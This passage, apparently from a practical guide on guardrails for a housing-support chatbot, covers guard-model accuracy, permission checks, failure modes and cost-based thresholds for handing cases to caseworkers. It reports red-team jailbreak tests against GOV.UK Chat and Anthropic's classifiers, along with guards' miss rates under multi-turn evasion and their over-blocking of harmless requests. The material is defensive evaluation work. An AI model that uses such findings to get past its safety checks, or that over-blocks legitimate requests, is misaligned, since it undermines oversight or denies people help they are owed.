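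Checks before generation can be much faster than a full model call. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) compared small classifiers, models that only sort text into categories, on 607 messages. Two took about 0.02 seconds per message. The one not trained for the task wrongly flagged 85 of 238 harmless messages, while the trained one wrongly flagged 1. Training therefore greatly reduced false flags with almost no loss of speed, though a real service should expect worse results because the test messages came from the same domain as the training data.

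### Fixed formats and permission checks

Free text from a model is hard for software to check. If the model fills in named fields instead, ordinary code can check each one. GOV.UK Chat passes information to and from its model in JSON, a standard format for structured data. GDS says its work on prompts and formats helped the model cite the content it used and avoid inventing links.

*Agentic AI-RAN* (2026), a design for controlling mobile networks, goes further by using software to compare every output with the required format and with limits on what the network can do. If an output fails, the software replaces it with a cautious default and logs the rejection. The housing-support office could do the same with fields for the action, the amount and the rule. Its default should be a hand-off rather than a payment of zero, which may look cautious but is a refusal.

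Permission checks come last, when the model tries to act. A limit written into the model's instructions works only if the model follows it, but teams often assume it is enough. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined security rules that developers had written for AI coding agents and estimated that, by the strict standard human reviewers applied, only 4.4% had a matching built-in control and the rest depended on the model following them.

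Checking each action adds little delay. In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), a check took a median of 67.6 milliseconds on a laptop, nearly all of it spent starting the program and passing data to it.

Blocking legitimate work is a bigger problem. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) tested classifiers that decide which permissions an agent needs for a task. The most precise one granted too few permissions in 21% of tasks, all of which would have failed if the software had enforced its decisions. A team can make any check look strict by having it refuse more, so *Ajar* (2026) measures both the excess actions that a defence allows and the legitimate ones that it refuses. In one comparison of four defences, the one that allowed the fewest excess actions also refused the fewest legitimate ones, so a stricter defence does not always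 block more legitimate work.

A permission check also needs information about the circumstances of an action. In *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (2026), a language model checked proposed actions against a written policy without access to the system's state. It raised false alarms 25% of the time, and its balance of errors was no better than that of a list of banned patterns. A $250 payment may be correct for one tenant but a duplicate for another, and telling them apart requires the account history.

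### What the GOV.UK Chat pilots found

In March 2026, the Government Digital Service published *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat*, which gives results from two public pilots. In the first, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on a website. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in the GOV.UK app over four weeks. Staff scored 1,084 question-and-answer pairs from the first pilot and reviewed the answers to 1,338 in-scope questions from the second.

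The chatbot answered 88% of in-scope questions, and its accuracy reached 90%, up from 76% in the earliest benchmark. If the 90% refers to the answers it gave, then of every 100 in-scope questions, about 79 got an accurate answer, 9 got an answer with something wrong or missing, and 12 got none. Assessors counted an answer as accurate only if it met all the standards for published content, and many of the answers that failed covered only part of the question. This is a good result for such a broad service, but about one person in five did not get what they needed, and the chatbot could not pass them to an adviser.

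GDS also reported that 73% of surveyed app users found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied. These figures appear to be based on 45 responses (33 and 29 people, respectively), so they are only a rough guide.

The guardrails stopped all 508 jailbreak attempts. If the attempts were independent and future ones resemble them, this suggests a success rate below about 0.6%, with 95% confidence. But the post does not explain how the team identified attempts, and such a count can easily leave out the ones nobody noticed. GDS says no application of this type is completely foolproof.

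The chatbot became available in the app without publicity on 26 March 2026, and the Government Digital Service (GDS) officially launched it on 14 May. By then, more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions, and performance matched the recent pilot, according to GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). People without a smartphone can still read the guidance on the website. The user guidance, *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), calls the chatbot experimental and asks people to check its answers against the linked pages.

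### Showing an answer before checking it

GOV.UK Chat took an average of 10.7 seconds to answer. Users accepted this, but in a study of 144 people, satisfaction rose when GDS simulated faster answers for some of them. Streaming can make a chatbot feel faster by showing the first words while the model is still writing the rest. It tested well with users, but GDS says it would have to redesign some of its guardrails before introducing it.

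The existing output check runs on the complete answer, and the user sees nothing until the answer passes. If the answer were streamed, a tenant might read "You qualify for a payment" before the check found that the rule cited in the next sentence does not exist. Software can remove the text from the screen, but she may already have told her landlord. A partial answer is also harder to check than a complete one, because the first sentence may be correct only under a condition stated in the third.

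Some guards check text as the model produces it. One of them, *PGuard* (2026), wrongly intercepted 2.3% to 2.8% of harmless responses in ordinary text traffic, depending on the version, as well as 3.7% to 5.1% of harmless questions. A system can also let the answer through and finish the check afterwards. OpenAI sometimes does this with its slower safety checks, according to *Exstill* (2026), a chip-design paper that reviews how AI companies screen their traffic. This helps the company find misuse but does not protect a person who has already read a wrong answer.

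The housing-support office could avoid most of the problem by immediately showing staff-approved links to the relevant rules, then releasing the explanation one checked sentence at a time. Decisions and payments should wait for the full check, since a tenant gains very little from seeing half a decision a few seconds early.

### How well guard models perform

Many teams use a guard model, which someone else has trained to label text as safe or unsafe, instead of writing their own checks. In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 guard models on more than 100,000 examples in eight domains. They took rules from over 150 real policy documents, had a language model write examples that broke each rule, and then produced harmless examples on the same topics.

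The table gives results for five guards on requests based on three of those sources: a Bank for International Settlements report on finance, American Bar Association guidance on legal ethics, and Google's workplace policies.

| Guard model | Finance: caught | Finance: false blocks | Law: caught | Law: false blocks | Workplace: caught | Workplace: false blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3B (IBM) | 89% | 3.5% | 70% | 14% | 88% | 36% |
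| WildGuard (AllenAI) | 85% | 0.9% | 55% | 1.1% | 65% | 15% |
| LlamaGuard 4 (Meta) | 58% | 45% | 61% | 62% | 34% | 2.6% |
| Bedrock Guardrail (Amazon) | 57% | 12% | 30% | 11% | 47% | 3.6% |
| Azure Content Safety (Microsoft) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.6% | 0% |

No guard did well everywhere. On legal requests, LlamaGuard 4 blocked harmless messages slightly more often than harmful ones, so a team would have been better off without it. Azure's filter blocked no harmless messages because it blocked almost nothing. Even WildGuard, which looks like the best compromise in the table, blocked 88% of harmless conversations in a set based on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

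The researchers deliberately made the test hard by disguising the harmful finance requests as well-meaning ones and filling many harmless examples with alarming subjects. Both kinds of error would probably be rarer in everyday traffic. The guards also date from 2025 or earlier. A newer one, described in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026), wrongly flagged only 4% of harmless prompts in a test of whether guards overreact to alarming terms.

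Kang and colleagues conclude that larger guards are not always better, partly because the small version of LlamaGuard 3 got a higher average score than the large one. That comparison is weak evidence, because the small version did about as well as chance. It caught 43% of harmful finance requests based on the Bank for International Settlements report and blocked 48% of harmless ones, with similar results on Google's workplace policies (46% and 44%). It outscored the large version because the metric, F1, ignores harmless messages that a guard correctly lets through. A guard that blocked everything would get 0.67 on a balanced test, compared with the small version's 0.485. Anyone choosing a guard should therefore ask for the detection rate and the false-block rate separately.

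A guard's results can also change with the format of the text. Granite Guardian 3B caught 70% of the harmful legal requests when given only the request, but 3% when given the request together with a model's reply. *TRACE* (2026), which tested 18 guards on a different collection, found that Google's ShieldGemma models blocked far too much harmless material. In the Poly-Guard tests on finance and law, the same family blocked almost no harmless material. The housing-support office can learn more by running a guard on the labelled messages it collected for its scope than by reading any published ranking.

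Teams can usually adjust how readily a guard blocks, but catching more harmful requests also means blocking more harmless ones. *Conf-Guard* (2026) tested one guard on conversations in which people tried over several turns to get harmful help. At a false-block rate of 1%, the guard missed 89% of the attempts, and at 15% it still missed 63%. Guards also differ widely in how well they withstand deliberate evasion, and Kang and colleagues found that none of the leading guards withstood every attempt.

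A guard may get credit for the model's own refusals. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) separated the two and found that the guard's share of the refusals was 0%, 45% or 99%, depending on what the guard could read. Logging which part of the service stopped each request avoids this confusion.

### Classifiers trained for one kind of harm

Guards can work much better when they look for one well-defined danger. Anthropic has used its Constitutional Classifiers to stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It trains them on artificial examples generated from a written list of what is and is not allowed. The first version, in 2025, had one classifier for the input and one for the output. *Exstill* reports that this version cut the success rate of 10,000 artificial jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It also raised refusals in Claude's live traffic by 0.38 percentage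 points and computing costs by 23.7%.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the successor, which judges each answer together with the question that led to it. It works in three steps:

1. A probe, which is a very small calculation on numbers the main model already produces while writing, scores every conversation.
2. If the score is above a threshold, as happened with about 5.5% of traffic, a larger classifier reads the conversation too.
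3. Software combines the two scores, with weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier, and blocks the answer if the result is too high.

The checks need 3.5% of the computing power of the older design. In a month-long trial alongside live traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries. Testers then spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts to defeat it. They found one serious weakness but no single method that got detailed answers to all eight test questions.

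The fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% overstates what the new design achieved. When the researchers ran their own version of the old design, it refused 0.073% of queries, and an intermediate design refused 0.036%. The evidence on security is encouraging but limited. Testers found one serious weakness in the new design in 198,000 attempts. They had found 13 in the old design in 695,000 attempts, and at that rate they would have found about four in the new one, so the improvement could be partly luck. All the researchers work at Anthropic, but the saving in computing power is large enough to be convincing anyway.

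The office can copy the two-stage design, although these classifiers would not help a tenant who gets wrong advice about rent. Suppose a quick check takes 0.02 seconds and a careful one takes 2 seconds. If every message gets the quick check and only the 5.5% it flags get the careful one, the average is 0.13 seconds per message. The quick check has to err towards flagging too many messages, because the messages it passes are not checked again.

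### When a check itself breaks

A check can crash, time out or return a result the software cannot read. The service then either fails closed, which stops everything, or fails open, which lets everything through unchecked. *Countermind* (2025), a security design for language models, fails closed by default. It suggests that failing open might suit a non-critical system where staying available matters more.

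*AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots, adds a useful exception. If the check breaks, the robot may not continue its task, but it may still take a few actions its operators approved in advance, such as stopping or asking for human help. *AuthGuard-R* also warns against letting the controller carry out the model's proposed action simply because the check has crashed.

The housing-support office should make this choice for each check, based on what would happen if the check disappeared for an hour:

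- **The payment check fails closed.** A late payment is bad for a tenant, but staff can still make it, whereas the office may not recover money that it has wrongly sent.
- **The output check fails closed, with a substitute.** The service withholds the model's answer and shows links to the published rules.
- **The detector for urgent messages switches to a simpler method.** Failing open would leave eviction cases with the model, and failing closed would send every message to staff. A plain list of words such as "eviction" and "court" is cruder, but it keeps working.
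- **The check on tone fails open.** An abrupt answer is better than none, and staff can read the unchecked answers later.

Failing closed also delays messages. The model handles 540 messages an hour, so a ten-minute failure would hold up 90 of them. The eight caseworkers can take only 20 extra cases an hour between them, so they would need four and a half hours to clear the backlog. The service therefore has to keep each message and its original date, not just display an error. The same applies when the model itself fails, but that failure lasts longer and needs its own plan.

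### What to tell someone whose request is blocked

Most people who see a block message are probably honest, because most messages are harmless. *GENSEC02-BP01 Implement guardrails to mitigate harmful or incorrect model responses*, guidance from Amazon Web Services (AWS), tells developers to define what happens when a guardrail blocks something. Its two examples, adding a disclaimer and refusing to show the response, give the user no alternative.

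In 2024, GDS considered telling users which guardrail an answer had failed, but began with a single general message. This was quicker to build and doesn't show attackers where the limits are, but it leaves honest users guessing whether to reword the question, remove something or give up. It is better to be specific about anything the user can fix, be vague only about security, and always offer another route.

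| Why the service stopped | What the tenant reads | What she can do next |
|---|---|---|
| Card number in the message | "We removed a card number from your message. Please don't send card details here." | Carry on as normal |
| Request out of scope | "This service can't help with evictions. Our housing advisers can." | Call the advisers, or have one call her |
| Draft failed the output check | "We couldn't produce an answer we're confident in. You did nothing wrong." | Send the same message to a caseworker with one click |
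| Suspected misuse | "We can't answer this message here. If you need help with rent, please reword it or call us." | Reword the message or call |
| Broken check | "Part of our service isn't working. We've saved your request with today's date." | Wait for a reply by a stated time, or call if it is urgent |

The third message matters most, because without it a tenant may conclude that the office has refused her claim. She should not have to type her message again, and after a second block in a row the office should offer her a person without waiting for her to ask. It must also be able to connect her to one. Some people in the GOV.UK Chat pilots wanted an adviser who could see their personal information, but the service could not connect them. GDS says it is working on passing such users to the right department within the same conversation.

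## Choosing when the system should hand a case to a person

A button that connects a blocked tenant to a caseworker helps only if a caseworker is free, and the housing-support office's eight caseworkers have time for just 20 more cases an hour. The office therefore has to decide which of the model's outputs are doubtful enough to justify six minutes of a caseworker's time.

### Why most alarms are false

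Suppose the model produces 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are harmful. A check catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 3% of the good ones. It stops 95 harmful outputs, misses 5, and blocks 297 good ones. Only about 24% of the 392 outputs it stops are harmful.

Most of the check's alarms are false, even though nothing is wrong with it, because good outputs outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1. The 3% of good outputs it flags therefore outnumber the 95% of harmful outputs it catches. The share of false alarms rises if a better model produces fewer harmful outputs. If only 10 outputs in 10,000 were harmful, about 97% of the same check's alarms would be false.

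One remedy is to add a second check. If it is as good as the first and its errors are independent, the result depends on what the service does when the two disagree.

| Arrangement | Harmful outputs missed | False blocks | Share of stopped outputs that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 5 | 297 | 24% |
| Two checks, stop if either raises an alarm | 0.25 | 585 | 15% |
| Two checks, stop only if both do | 9.75 | 9 | 91% |

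The 0.25 is 5% of 5% of 100, and it is probably too optimistic. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), on protection systems at the Large Hadron Collider, explains that when two barriers are each reliable, even a small chance that one cause defeats both can account for most of the risk. Suppose that 2 of the 100 harmful outputs are ambiguous in a way that makes both checks miss them. Each check still catches 95%, but about 2.1 harmful outputs get past both instead of 0.25.

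Language models share errors of this kind. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge the logical relation between the texts in each of 1,000 pairs of short texts. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs. If their errors had been independent, they would all have been wrong on fewer than one. Kohli calculates that the nine votes contained about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. Even when the models were unanimous, they were wrong 9% of the time. People disagree about many of the pairs, which probably raised the error rates, but legal questions gave a similar result. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, and a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. More accurate models may not solve this, since *Correlated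 Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that their errors were more closely correlated.

The office will therefore gain more from a second check that uses different information. Software that looks up the rent account is unlikely to repeat a language model's misreading of the tenant's message.

### Deriving the threshold from costs

In 1970, C. K. Chow published the standard rule for deciding when a pattern-recognition machine should decline to answer. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives a version in which a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and declining carries a smaller penalty, c. The machine should decline when its chance of being wrong is greater than c.

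The office assigns a loss of 100 to a wrong outcome and a loss of 5 to a human review. If an output has a chance p of being wrong, the average loss from sending it is 100p, while the loss from giving it to a perfect reviewer is always 5. The office should therefore hand the case over when p is above 5/100, or 0.05.

In practice, its caseworkers err in 3% of the cases they review, which adds 0.03 × 100 = 3 to the cost of each hand-off. This brings the total to 8 and raises the threshold to 0.08. An output with a 6% chance of error should go out unreviewed, because a review would cost more than it saves. At a 1% error rate, sending all 540 outputs an hour without review costs 540, while reviewing them all would cost 4,320.

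The office can use the same threshold to decide what to do with alarms. An output stopped by the single check has a 24% chance of being harmful, so it should go to a caseworker. If there are two independent checks and only one raises an alarm, the chance is 1.6%, slightly above the 1% for outputs in general. The office should send that output, provided that the checks really are independent.

Some errors cost more than others, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) describes a version of Chow's rule in which the cost of declining varies by case. The office can vary the cost of an error as well:

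threshold = cost of review ÷ cost of error + reviewer's error rate

If a wrong answer about a deadline counts as 500, the threshold is 5/500 + 0.03 = 0.04. For a small overpayment that counts as 50, it is 5/50 + 0.03 = 0.13. The threshold never falls below 0.03, however serious the error, because when the model's chance of being wrong is lower than that, the reviewer is more likely to be wrong than the model.

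Evictions and proposed refusals still go to a person whatever the score, since the estimate reflects only what the model has seen.

#### When there are not enough caseworkers

Suppose 30 of the 540 outputs in an hour have a chance of error above 0.08, but the caseworkers can take only 20. They should take the 20 riskiest. If the least risky of these has a 0.12 chance of error, 0.12 becomes the threshold, and the shortage has the same effect as raising the loss from a hand-off from 8 to 12 points. The other ten outputs, at about 0.10 each, would contain about one error on average, compared with 0.3 if caseworkers reviewed them. A ninth caseworker would save 20 points of loss an hour, after subtracting the points assigned to the reviews.

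*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) derives the general rule for a system that sends questions to a queue of experts. The system should hand over a question when the expected loss from the model's error exceeds the burden of the review plus the delay it adds for later questions. The threshold therefore depends on the length of the queue, and when the queue is full, the system has to give the model's answer, however doubtful it is.

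Sending fewer cases to a person when the queue is long would be a bad policy for a housing office, because a tenant who writes on a busy Monday would get less protection than one who writes on a quiet Thursday with the same problem. The office should set a ceiling, perhaps 0.15, above which a case waits for a person however long the queue is.

### Estimating the chance of error

A threshold of 0.08 is useful only if outputs with an estimated 8% chance of error are wrong about 8% of the time. Estimates that match the observed frequency at every level are called calibrated. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the probabilities are wrong. For example, suppose the model reports 98% confidence in 500 cases and 60 are wrong. The office would send all 500 without review because the estimated chance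 of error is only 2%, but the true chance is 12%, so all of them should have gone to a person. If the office has records like these, it can correct the estimate by treating a reported confidence of 98% as a 12% chance of error.

Asking a model how sure it is takes little effort, but the quality of these estimates varies greatly between models. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and had them give a probability that each answer was right. They measured the results with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. Guessing among four options and always reporting 25% scores 0.1875. The best two models scored 0.103, but five of the 15 did worse than the guessing baseline, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite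 scored 0.367. Newer models have since replaced several of these, and the questions were deliberately odd, including some that nobody could answer without having been in a particular place. The spread is still a good reason to test the exact model a service uses.

Another signal is whether the model gives the same answer when asked repeatedly. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 people collected for a graduate course, with 50 attempts at each question. Higher agreement was only weakly associated with correct answers. For 77% of the questions in a graduate-level science set, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, and 48% of those answers were wrong. That figure won't carry over to rent rules, because GPT-4.1 is an old model and the questions were hard, but the same problem may well occur there, since a model that misunderstands a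 rule can misunderstand it in the same way 50 times.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets a threshold with a mathematical guarantee, even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated. Suppose the office wants no more than 0.5% of cases to get a wrong automatic decision. Following the method that Vangala and Navya (2026), in *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages*, use for sorting texts, it would take four steps:

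1. Collect 399 past cases for which staff have established the correct outcome.
2. Score each case as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct outcome.
3. Rank the scores from lowest to highest and take the 398th, because 400 × 0.995 = 398. Say it is 0.70.
4. For each new case, keep every outcome to which the model gives a probability of at least 1 − 0.70 = 0.30. If exactly one outcome remains, use it. Otherwise, hand the case over.

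If the model gives "qualifies" 80% and "does not qualify" 20%, the method keeps only "qualifies" and the tenant gets an automatic result. At 65% and 35%, it keeps both outcomes and a caseworker decides. The kept outcomes include the correct one with a probability of at least 99.5%, so wrong automatic decisions make up at most 0.5% of all cases. This guarantee holds even if the model is poor, but more cases then go to a caseworker. With fewer than 199 past cases, the method would have to hand over every case.

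The guarantee requires the old and new cases to be exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same mix and their order doesn't matter. *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* (2026) explains that the guarantee is also only an average over all cases, so it may not hold for a particular tenant or group. Changing the model can undermine it too. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) works out which guarantees still hold when the model runs with a different configuration from the one used for calibration. The safest policy is to recalibrate after every change to the model or its instructions.

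The guarantee limits wrong automatic labels as a share of all cases, including those handed to a person, so most automatic labels can be wrong even when the limit holds. Vangala and Navya set a limit of 10% and tested their system on tweets in Oromo, a language the model had not been trained on. With a threshold based on other languages, the system labelled 9.3% of the tweets by itself and got about two-thirds of those wrong, but these errors made up only about 6% of all the Oromo tweets. Someone who receives an automatic decision cares about the chance that the decision is right, which *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) aims to guarantee instead. The office should report both the share of all cases that get a wrong automatic decision and the share of automatic decisions that are right.

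### Learning when the person is likely to be right

People, like models, find some cases harder than others, so a reviewer's error rate won't be 3% for every kind of case. The "learning to defer" method estimates how likely the model and the reviewer each are to be wrong on each kind. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) traces the method to Madras and colleagues (2018) and Mozannar and Sontag (2020).

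Suppose the model errs in 10% of cases with irregular wages, but caseworkers who add up the payslips by hand err in 20%. The simple threshold of 0.08 would send these cases to staff at a cost of 25 (5 for the hand-off and 20 for expected errors), compared with 10 for leaving them with the model. In cases about who lives in the household, the model may err in 6% and caseworkers, who can phone and ask, in 0.5%. A hand-off then costs 5.5 and the model's answer costs 6, so a person should take the case even though the model's error rate is below the threshold.

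The best-known test is CoDoC, which Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues built for medical images and described in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (2022). CoDoC leaves the diagnostic model unchanged. It uses past cases to estimate whether the model or the clinicians are more often right at a given model confidence score, and defers to the clinicians at the scores where they do better.

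CoDoC was tested on stored mammograms from 25,856 women in the UK, 414 of whom had a confirmed cancer within 39 months. The usual British process, in which two people read each image and a third may settle disagreements, found 67.6% of the cancers and correctly cleared 96.1% of the women without cancer. When CoDoC deferred doubtful cases to the same process, the figures were 68.3% and 96.9%, which cut false alarms from about 39 to 31 per 1,000 women without cancer. Clinicians' workload fell by 66%. The test used recorded decisions, so it could not show how clinicians would behave if they saw only the deferred cases.

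Deferral can help only if the confidence score separates cases the model handles better from cases the clinician handles better. The deferral tool CoDoC outperformed both the model alone and the clinician alone for three of five commercial tuberculosis-screening systems. For the other two, Dvijotham and colleagues showed that no rule based on the score could have produced a significant improvement.

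Later studies have used more than stored decisions. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, the Swedish MASAI trial assigned about 90% of examinations to one human reader with AI support. The AI-supported process found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 screens, compared with 5.1 under the usual process, and reduced workload by 44.3%. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, 22 readers settled 8,732 disputed cases from two British centres. They corrected many of the AI's false alarms but also overruled it for some women who later turned out to have cancer.

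### Experiments with language models

An instruction such as "pass the case on if you are unsure" leaves the threshold to the model. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 20 models would decline questions with false premises, missing details or no known answer. Training models to reason step by step made them 24% worse on average at declining such questions.

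Newer models still often choose different actions when given the same case. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) tested three models on 50 synthetic medical cases, showing them 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the evidence in each, for 200 situations in total. The models could make a diagnosis, ask for one more fact or defer to a clinician. In 137 of the 200 situations, they did not all choose the same action. When shown all the evidence, Qwen 3.8 27B still asked for more in half the cases, Gemini 3.7 Flash in 6% and GPT-5.6 Terra in 2%. Asking was not unreasonable, since the models had no information about whether any evidence remained, but switching a service from one model to another could immediately change when it hands cases to a person.

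A threshold outside the model avoids this and does not seem to reduce accuracy. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained to decline doubtful questions with models trained only to answer correctly. For the second group, a separate confidence estimator withheld doubtful answers. The comparison used three models and three sets of factual questions, and matched the share of questions each method answered. The external threshold gave an error rate 1.5 percentage points lower on average than the best of three training methods, though it had the lower error rate in only 17 of 27 comparisons. It is also easy to adjust, which an office needs if, for example, two caseworkers are ill that morning. The rival method answered much the same share of questions even after retraining with different rewards.

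The most useful experiment for a casework office comes from cancer research. Oni, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication*, had GPT-5-mini read patients' treatment histories and decide where each new course of treatment began. Clinicians had already judged all 136 patients. The researchers simulated several ways of choosing batches of patients for review, continuing each simulation until no more than 5% of patients had an uncorrected error.

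| How the system chose patients for review | Share that clinicians had to review |
|---|---|
| At random | 81.9% |
| Lowest stated confidence | 62.2% |
| How often clinicians had overturned similar decisions | 44.6% |
| Perfect knowledge of the errors | 29.8% |

Stated confidence did poorly because the model rated 96% of its decisions at 8 or more out of 10. The 44.6% figure is slightly optimistic, since a real team can't see the true error rate and has to stop when its estimate reaches 5%. In the simulation, the estimate reached 5% after a median of 56% of patients, compared with 84% using stated confidence, so the advantage remains large. The office could copy the method with little effort by recording how often caseworkers overturn each kind of draft.

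Choosing a model by accuracy alone can also mean more human review. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 systems on 750 audits of patient records. GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Sonnet 5 72.5%, but to reach a reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases and 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. If reliability meant only correct verdicts, a perfect reviewer could reach 76% by checking about 13% of cases at random. The published percentages must therefore reflect imperfect reviewers, stricter criteria or a margin for statistical error, and the difference between the two systems is more informative than either figure.

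A rise in accuracy on the cases the model keeps can overstate the benefit to the service. *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) reports accuracy of 71.5% when the system accepted every prediction and 84.4% on the 72.3% of cases it kept after checking. In an untested scenario where reviewers correct 70% of the errors in the remaining cases and introduce none, accuracy over all cases would be about 83.6%, and it would be lower with less careful reviewers.

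### Groups that wait longer, and cases that change

A single threshold can protect some people much less than others. Vangala and Navya tested this on news articles in 16 languages, most of them African, using a small model that runs on an ordinary computer. They set a conformal method to keep a set of labels that would include the correct one 90% of the time. With one threshold for all languages, the average rate was on target, but the rate for Somali was only 77.5%. With separate thresholds, the rate for every language was between 89.1% and 91.0%, and setting them took only 100 to 200 labelled examples per language.

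But the system also handed off far more cases. It now sent 42.9% of Somali articles to a person, up from 9.5%, compared with under 8% of Nigerian Pidgin articles. With a gap like this at the housing-support office, tenants who write in one language would wait for a caseworker far more often than tenants who write in another, who would usually get an answer in seconds. Equal error rates do not produce equal service, and *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) recommends monitoring both.

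*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) argues that handing over uncertain cases is "far from a neutral fix", because models tend to be least certain about groups that are rare in their training data. But hand-off rates can also differ for harmless reasons. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) examined a system that predicts pupils' answers to mathematics questions. Hand-off rates were between 19% and 22% whatever the pupil's gender, but rose from 15–18% for younger pupils to 22–29% for older ones, probably because older pupils get harder questions. The office should find out what is causing a gap before changing the threshold. If the model reads one language badly, raising the threshold for that group would shorten the queue, but its members would get more wrong decisions. It would be better to improve the model or hire caseworkers who speak that language.

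Thresholds also go out of date. When Vangala and Navya set their thresholds on one published batch of tweets and tested them on another from the same collection, the figure for Moroccan Arabic fell from 90% to 79.8%. A housing office could see a larger change in a week if a factory closed or the rent rules changed. The model might then make many more mistakes while remaining just as confident.

Hand-offs alone will not reveal this, because staff see only the cases the system already flags as doubtful. Saketos and colleagues point out that a system that becomes too confident about one kind of case stops sending it for review, so it never receives the corrections that would expose the mistake. They therefore assume the worst about any confidence level with few reviewed cases. The office can also send caseworkers a random one in 100 of the outputs below the threshold, which is about five an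 hour or 200 a week. If 0.5% of these outputs are wrong, staff will find about one error a week, and if a new rule raises the rate to 5%, they will find about ten. The sample uses a quarter of the caseworkers' spare time, so the threshold for other cases must rise slightly further.

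## Keeping the service running when the model is unavailable

When the model is unavailable, the housing-support office has to handle 540 requests an hour another way. A fallback that works for a five-minute outage may be useless during a three-week one.

### How a service loses its model

The most familiar cause of unavailability is an outage, in which all or many requests fail. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) classified 156 serious incidents in cloud-hosted language models as failures of infrastructure, model configuration, operations or the software that runs the model. The fault can also be in something the model relies on. Anthropic (2026) reported in November that a Microsoft fault had disrupted Claude's access to customers' email and calendars for about a day. Claude still answered requests, but this was of little use to services that needed the emails.

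A very slow model is as bad as an outage if the tenant gives up waiting. Suppliers also limit how many requests a customer may send per minute, and the office is most likely to reach that limit on its busiest day.

Suppliers and resellers regularly retire old model versions. On 31 July 2026, GitHub (2026) announced that its coding assistant, Copilot, would drop several models on 1 September, and named a replacement for each. For Gemini 3.1 Pro it suggested Gemini 3.6 Flash, from a lighter line of models. A month is enough to test a replacement if the office has already written its tests. A government order can remove a model without notice, as happened in June 2026.

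Finally, the office may choose to switch the model off, for example because it has been misreading a new rent rule. Software that watches for failed calls will not detect this problem, because the model still replies promptly. A named member of staff therefore needs to be able to switch it off manually. Staff should also find the cause before turning on a substitute, because if the fault is an outdated rulebook, a second model reading the same rulebook will probably make the same mistake.

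### Measured outages

Anthropic and OpenAI publish the share of time their services were available over the past 90 days. In spring 2026, the figure for Anthropic's API, which other organisations' software uses to call its models, was about 99.05%. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) called this substandard for business use. The figure has since improved. The June and August figures below come from Anthropic's status page (2026) and a later version of that page, and the September figures come from Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime*.

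| 90 days ending | Service | Available | Equivalent outage in a 30-day month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late April 2026 | Claude API | 99.05% | 6.8 hours |
| 10 June 2026 | Claude API | 99.17% | 6.0 hours |
| 26 August 2026 | Claude API | 99.46% | 3.9 hours |
| 4 September 2026 | Claude API | 99.5% | 3.6 hours |
| 4 September 2026 | ChatGPT | 99.64% | 2.6 hours |
| 4 September 2026 | OpenAI APIs | 99.94% | 26 minutes |

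These figures are only a rough guide to what one customer will experience. OpenAI cautions that its figures are averages over all models, subscription tiers and types of error. Many failures also affect only some requests. GitHub's *Claude Fable 5 experiencing degraded performance* (2026) reports that Fable 5 returned errors to Copilot users for four and a half hours on 16 July 2026. The error rate averaged 1.4% but peaked at 30.85%, so a customer's experience depended heavily on when they used the model during that period.

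### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

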